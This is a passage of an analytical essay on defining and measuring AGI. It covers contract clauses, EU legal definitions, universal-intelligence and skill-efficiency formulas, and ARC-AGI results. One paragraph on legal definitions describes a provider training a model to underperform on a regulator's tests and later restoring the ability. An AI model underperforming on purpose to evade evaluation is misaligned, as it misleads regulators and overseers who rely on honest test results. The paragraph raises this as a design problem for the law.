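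A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. Willison quotes a report that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder describes this as a condition added to the requirement of outperforming people at most commercially valuable work. If so, the financial test could only delay a declaration of AGI. TechRepublic's account suggests instead that reaching the profit threshold could itself have ended some of Microsoft's rights.

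The reported test still required someone to judge how much the systems were *able* to earn, even though money is easier to count than intelligence. Profit is also a poor sign of generality. A system that only designed successful drugs might earn $100 billion, while a far more general one might earn little because competitors offered something similar. The condition makes more sense as protection for investors, who wanted their returns before OpenAI could cut off access.

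In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This dealt with the conflict of interest, though the experts would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant. The new terms also made the verdict less important. Microsoft told investors that its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights would continue "until AGI or through 2030", and that its rights to models and products would run through 2032.

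OpenAI and Microsoft announced in February 2026 that these terms still applied, but replaced them two months later. OpenAI (2026) said that Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, though it would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and *The Verge* both infer that the AGI clause no longer applies. They are very probably right, though the announcement only summarises the contract.

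In September, OpenAI's president suggested that AGI had arrived. Under the earlier terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent the question to the panel, and Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on the panel's decision. Such a declaration would apparently have no effect on either under the April terms.

### What the law needs from a definition

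A scientific definition of generality should reflect how wide a range of tasks a system can actually do. Scientists can express generality in degrees, admit uncertainty and revise the definition as they learn more. A company planning a product needs to know in advance whether a rule will apply, and it would reasonably object if the standard changed after the product went on sale. A threshold based on training compute works for the company because its engineers can estimate the number of operations before training begins. The same threshold would be nearly useless to a scientist, since two models trained with the same number of operations may have very different abilities.

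Legal definitions also have to work when developers want to fail the test. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but some would prefer low ones if high scores brought legal duties. A provider could train its model to refuse translation requests, or to do badly on the regulator's questions, and then restore the ability for selected customers. Training compute is harder to disguise, although a company could stop just below the threshold. The exception for smaller models that are still general makes that tactic less useful.

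Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Rules are predictable but catch some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones, while standards fit each case better but leave people unsure what they may do. The Commission combined the two, using the number of operations as a rule for ordinary cases and "significant generality" as a standard for unusual ones. This seems a sensible compromise when a mistake mostly means unnecessary paperwork. It would have been much riskier in the AGI clause, where one disputed verdict could have ended rights worth billions of dollars.

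Lists can still work well in law when the items themselves matter. The AI Act lists high-risk uses, including choosing job applicants and marking exams, because lawmakers were worried about those particular uses. Doing one of them is not meant to be evidence of a system's other abilities. The same is true of ordinary purchases. A hospital that wants its consultations transcribed can specify the languages, the acceptable error rate and who will check the transcripts without deciding whether the software is generally intelligent.

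## Definitions that do not rest on a fixed list

Like European lawmakers, some researchers have given up on a list of tasks and tried several other ways to define generality. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, sorts definitions of AGI into four families and finds a weakness in each.

| Family | What makes a system general | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of tasks | It can do any intellectual task that a person can, about as well | Nobody can finish the list, and a big enough collection of narrow abilities could come close to passing |
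| Transfer to new tasks | It can learn any such task from a reasonable amount of experience | "Learning" could mean anything from reading a prompt to full retraining |
| Set of capabilities | It has reasoning, planning, memory, perception and so on | The set is never complete, and having every part may not add up to general intelligence |
| Single mechanism | One underlying mechanism produces all its abilities | The proposed mechanisms are often impossible to compute or to check |

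The informal checklist belongs to the first family and the ten-ability battery of Hendrycks and colleagues to the third, so both are lists.

Kriuk's proposal is closest to the second family. He calls a system narrow if someone outside it has to change it whenever circumstances require new behaviour. By this definition most language models are narrow, because somebody has to write a new prompt or retrain the model for each new job. The definition removes the problem of choosing tasks, since it depends on who does the adapting. But it puts instructing a model in the same category as rebuilding it. An employee who adopts a client's preferred spelling because the manager asked has also changed in response to someone outside. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig regard a model's response to new instructions as the best evidence that it is general, which seems closer to how we judge people.

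### Every computable task at once

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expresses each part of that definition mathematically. The agent (a person, an animal or a program) takes actions. The environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

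In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern. A translation task would show the agent a German sentence and reward it for a good English translation.

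The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward summed over every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E contains every environment that a computer program can produce and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that needs a 10-digit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 digits has a weight of about one in a million. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that unequal weights are unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all have the same share.

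The sum covers every task, so nobody can pick tasks to suit a system. There is no pass mark to dispute, and the formula specifies how to combine the results. Specialized systems also score badly, because the sum includes chess under every possible change of rules. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

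Nobody can calculate the score, however. It covers infinitely many environments, and even a single weight can be impossible to find. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists among the measure's main limitations. One remedy it considers is to favour environments that a computer can produce quickly instead of those with short programs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also tries to make the idea usable, and calls the original "only a theoretical definition".

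The weights can also reintroduce a choice of tasks, because they depend on program length, which depends on the language the program is written in. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) recalls his earlier proof that the choice of language can be used to favour any environment. Suppose that in some invented language the one-digit program "1" produces a game of chess, and every other program has to begin with ten zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other computable tasks share a weight of at most 1/1,024. A chess computer would be close to the most intelligent agent possible. The formula allows this language, though nobody would seriously propose it.

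The weights are odd even with an ordinary programming language. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the simplest problems count for far too much. The coin game needs only a short program, so it gets a large weight. An environment that tests translation has to contain a good deal of German and English, so its program is very long and its weight is practically zero. The same is true of environments that test essays, code and spoken dialogue. A system could therefore fail every familiar task on the universal list and lose almost no points.

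A defender could answer that an agent which learns well in countless simple environments must have a very good learning method, which would probably work on German too. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about tasks that have almost no weight in the definition, and it needs the same kind of evidence as the inference from passing the five listed tasks to general capability.

### Skill gained for the experience it took

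In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that developers who know a task in advance, as they do with a fixed list, can reach any level of skill at it by building in knowledge or training on unlimited data. High skill is then evidence of how much knowledge and data they supplied. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it got.

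His formula, somewhat simplified, is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ]

The sum runs over the possible courses of training, C, that bring the system to a chosen level of skill, each weighted by its probability p(C). *ARCLE* (2024) explains that G is the difficulty of generalising, P is the system's prior knowledge and E is its experience. G is large when the test situations differ a lot from those in training. The weight w reflects how much we value skill at that task.

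Suppose two systems learn to play a card game equally well, with G at 0.5 and P at 10 for both. The first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 990. The first scores 0.5/(10 + 10), or 0.025, and the second scores 0.5/(10 + 990), or 0.0005, so the first is 50 times as intelligent by this measure.

Chollet defines these quantities in terms of program length, as Legg and Hutter did, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects more broadly to putting any number on generalisation.

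Chollet also rejects the idea of a single scale for all possible minds. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so a set of fitness tests would reveal a general factor, but even a very fit person can't survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. So he thinks generality must always be defined over some range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one we can sensibly use at present.

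This deals well with training to the test, which the informal list doesn't account for. Somebody still has to decide which tasks are in the range and how much each one counts.

### What the ARC results show

Chollet's practical test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no language and are supposed to need only knowledge people have from a very early age, such as knowing that objects persist and that other agents have goals, and being able to count small numbers. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces these puzzles with small games without instructions.

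*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, describes how between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and how the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that somebody solved each puzzle, and an individual would usually score lower.

AI systems have improved at these tests extraordinarily fast. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles and that three other teams also passed 85%. On ARC-AGI-3, the leading models scored below 1% in March. As they did for GPT-6 Astra, the latest results depend a lot on the software around the model:

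| Model | Keeps only the notes it chooses to write | Keeps its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model had got past the first level with the official software.

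On ARC-AGI-3, there is direct but limited evidence that models now learn new skills as efficiently as people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model worked out each game's rules and wrote them down in its own shorthand. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't learn anything unfamiliar.

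But the score leaves out most of what Chollet put in the denominator. It counts the actions a model takes inside a game but ignores the enormous amount of text, and possibly of similar games, in its training data. In his 2019 paper, Chollet warned that AI systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test". A model trained on much of the web surely has more. The puzzles avoid language and facts partly so that this knowledge won't help, but practice on similar puzzles certainly does.

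Developers have had years to practise on ARC, and The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to its specific logic. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, gives an inside view of a leading competition entry that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. He credits many separate design and training choices, none of them decisive alone. The most telling result may be one that Faisal mentions, in which a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is higher than the score of the best competition entry of 2025, though on different puzzles, and a model that small can hardly be good at much else.

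So although each puzzle is new, it belongs to a familiar kind, and developers can train systems to do well on that kind just as they can train them to play chess. Even a correct answer may not show that a system has a rule it can reuse in closely related cases. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether systems that solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have such a rule, and Mancoridis and colleagues asked much the same question about haiku.

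The games are also a weak test of lasting memory. Frieder's agents learned by writing confirmed rules and failed guesses into files, while the model stayed unchanged. That is a sensible way to learn a game in an afternoon, though Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably call it a contortion. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether this method would still work after six months in a job.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It uses each version of the test to measure the remaining gap between AI and humans, and replaces it when systems catch up. ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will require systems to invent new ideas. The target moves, but the foundation announces each change and keeps the old scores, so it broadly follows the rule that Aguilera Briones suggested. Because each test is designed to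 be replaced, the series will not give a final verdict on whether a system is general.

### Whether slow learning counts against a system

Chen and colleagues answer arguments like Chollet's by saying that a skill is no less real for having been learned slowly. Someone who took thirty years to learn the piano plays as well as a prodigy who sounds the same.

How much early results should count is a choice, because which agent is better can depend on how long the job lasts. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it is behind by 900 to 936.

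I think Chen and colleagues are right about skills that a system already has. A hospital that needs transcripts today has no reason to care how many recordings the developer used. Their reply is weaker for tasks that nobody has tested. A system that needed a million examples for each skill it has will probably need a great many for the next one, and those examples may not exist for a rare language or a new company's procedures. A system that passes all five tasks on the list has those skills however it learned them, but the passes are better evidence of a sixth skill if it needed few examples to learn the first five.

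A defender can add that the models' slow learning happened once, in training, and that they now pick up many tasks from a few lines of instruction. GPT-3 already did this to some extent, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are much stronger evidence of it. If that is right, efficiency should be measured from the end of training, just as we don't count the millions of years of evolution when a child learns to read. The disagreement with Chollet is largely about this starting point. He would count inherited knowledge, for people as well as machines, so he wants tests that assume the same starting knowledge for both.

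### General over which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of generality has no meaning until someone specifies which tasks it covers, how likely each one is, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. Given all that, generality is the score we should expect on a task drawn at random:

generality = Σ μ(τ) × Π(τ, A; B), summed over all tasks τ

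Here μ(τ) is the probability of task τ, and Π is system A's performance on it within a budget B of computing, memory, time and tools.

The formula is useful because most of the other definitions are versions of it with different weights. An average over the five familiar tasks gives each a weight of one fifth and every other task a weight of zero. Universal intelligence halves a task's weight for each extra binary digit in its program. A survey of office work would give another set of weights. If a system scores 0.9 on office tasks and 0.2 on physical ones, its generality is 0.83 when nine tasks in ten are office tasks and 0.48 when four in ten are, and both figures are correct for the weights used.

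Majumdar also proves that very small changes in the mix of tasks can turn a general system into one that isn't. Suppose "general" means a success rate of at least 95%, and a system achieves 96%. Replacing 2% of its tasks with ones it always fails lowers its rate to 94.1%, so it no longer counts as general.

This result is less alarming than it sounds. The system in the example has barely changed, and replacing 2% of the tasks can change its average success rate by at most two percentage points. The label is fragile because it depends on a pass mark, which is a good reason to report the success rate instead. The result matters more if a small change means changing every task slightly, because that can change the success rate a lot. In some studies, changing the names in an arithmetic problem sharply lowered a model's score.

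Another of his theorems is that no procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, even if the system does the checking itself. It follows from the same family of results as the halting problem. The theorem rules out a perfect method that works for every possible system, but software buyers don't need one. If people agreed on a population of tasks, a tester could draw 1,000 at random and estimate a system's success rate to within about three percentage points.

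The main difficulty is agreeing on which population of tasks to sample. It could be what people ask chatbots, what employers pay for, or everything an adult does in a week, and each would favour different systems. Someone still has to choose which tasks count, as with a checklist, but stating the distribution makes that choice explicit. Results from a sample can also support a claim about the whole distribution, while success on five chosen tasks can't support a claim about all tasks.

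### Aiming for fast adaptation instead

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose dropping generality as a goal. They argue that people aren't general either, and that we only feel general because we can't notice what we are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. Computers beat him easily, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

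Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

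Goldfeder and colleagues rate the definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent, because these definitions describe human abilities as general when those abilities are limited. Both sides seem to be right about their own definition. No person can do everything computable in a lifetime, but "general" rarely means that in ordinary English. A general hospital is still general if it doesn't treat animals. The objection is mostly about a word, as Goldfeder and colleagues partly admit, though they think words matter a lot when they name a whole field's goal.

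Their alternative is an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do, and can also do useful things people can't. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks. They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system with limited resources does better when it devotes them to fewer tasks. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem.

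The theorem is weaker support than it looks. Chollet also cites it, but notes that it gives equal weight to every possible problem, most of which would never arise in our universe. Real tasks have a lot in common, so one method can outperform another on nearly all of them. General models have a mixed record on the listed tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in the 2025 translation comparison, but in transcription, small specialised systems were still excellent and much cheaper.

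Speed of adaptation is a better guide to untested tasks than past results are, and measuring it would quickly reveal a system that is only ten separate programs behind one menu. But a tester still has to choose which new tasks to time, and the word "important" now determines which tasks count, as the list did before. Goldfeder and colleagues object to OpenAI's definition of AGI because it would require testing against an ever-growing set of jobs, but checking their own definition would require testing against the same set.

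### Keeping generality and dropping intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, take almost the opposite view. They think that generality is the part worth keeping and that "intelligence" causes the trouble. They separate three assumptions that people tend to make together:

- generality, that a system should do well across a wide range of tasks;
- stability, that some fixed set of tasks will go on representing what matters;
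- realism, that a real inner property called intelligence explains success.

Their measure of generality is expected performance on a task drawn from an environment. This is Majumdar's formula without the budget, but they use it to show that evaluation does not require the concept of intelligence, whereas Majumdar's point is that "AGI" means little on its own.

In one illustration, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for good average performance on all three. The second decides in advance that handball and badminton are the tasks that matter, and the resulting robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single quantity can satisfy the conflicting demands of the three sports.

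The story illustrates the point about fixed lists well, but it unfairly favours the first engineer, who knew that polo was coming. An environment of three named sports is itself a fixed list. A fairer contest would end with a fourth sport that none of the engineers had heard of.

Dhar and colleagues also draw on the theory of multitask learning, in which one model learns several tasks together. They derive an upper limit on the gap between measured and true error that shrinks by a factor of about √n when testing covers *n* tasks, so nine tasks would cut it to a third. This is a good argument for breadth and probably the best defence of long lists. But it assumes that the tasks are drawn at random from the environment, so the guarantee does not apply to tasks picked because a system could do them, however many there are.

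An average can hide an uneven profile, so they also look at how success falls as tasks get harder. If two systems each succeed at 80% of tasks, but one fails the hardest fifth and the other fails a scattered fifth that includes some very easy tasks, the first is far more predictable. To capture this difference, they define generality as one divided by the spread of a system's successes across levels of difficulty.

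As they define it, this second measure can rate a weaker system as more general. A system that does every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder comes out as eight times as general as one that does every task up to difficulty 4, because its successes are packed more closely together. The number makes sense only alongside a separate measure of how far up the difficulty scale a system gets. It also differs from average performance, although they call both generality.

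Their case against intelligence tests rests partly on evidence that users on LMArena, who vote between two models' answers, did not consistently prefer the models that scored higher on ARC-AGI. This counts against ARC-AGI as a guide to what people like, though users' votes also reflect things other than ability. They make a good case that a buyer or regulator can ask how widely and how reliably a system performs without first defining intelligence.

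### Judging a system in its role

*The next Turing tests*, a Policy Forum article in *Science* from August 2026, proposes to stop ranking systems by how close they come to people. Dhar and colleagues take their measure of spread from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo, one of the article's co-authors. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre, describes the three standpoints the article proposes.

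The first, diversity, concerns whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. A hospital buying transcription software would care how well it handles local accents, but not whether it can write poetry. There is no total score, so nobody has to decide how to weight memory against mathematics.

From the second standpoint, partnership, a system is judged by whether working with it makes people more capable over time or leaves them dependent and out of practice. The usual tests of essays, code or translation would not detect these effects, because they examine the system alone. *From Imitation to Insight*, King's E-Lab's write-up of a conference on the same theme, reports a similar consensus among participants that Turing's test had become a limiting metaphor and that new tests should also examine how systems affect people.

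Systemicity, the third, covers effects on everyone else. At the software company that doubled its accepted code changes, the models were clearly good at the item called "code", but people reviewed a smaller share of the changes. Whether the higher output justified the reduced review depends on how the company's software, customers and junior programmers fare over several years, which the managers could not have learned from any benchmark run before the purchase.

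The main difficulty with the proposal is that evidence about lost skills or harm to a profession takes years to gather, while a translation test takes days. By the time the evidence is in, the model will have been replaced several times. People will also disagree much more about what counts as beneficial than about whether a program runs. Somebody still has to write down what each role requires, usually as a list of tasks with pass marks, which is the kind of list that already works well in ordinary purchases.
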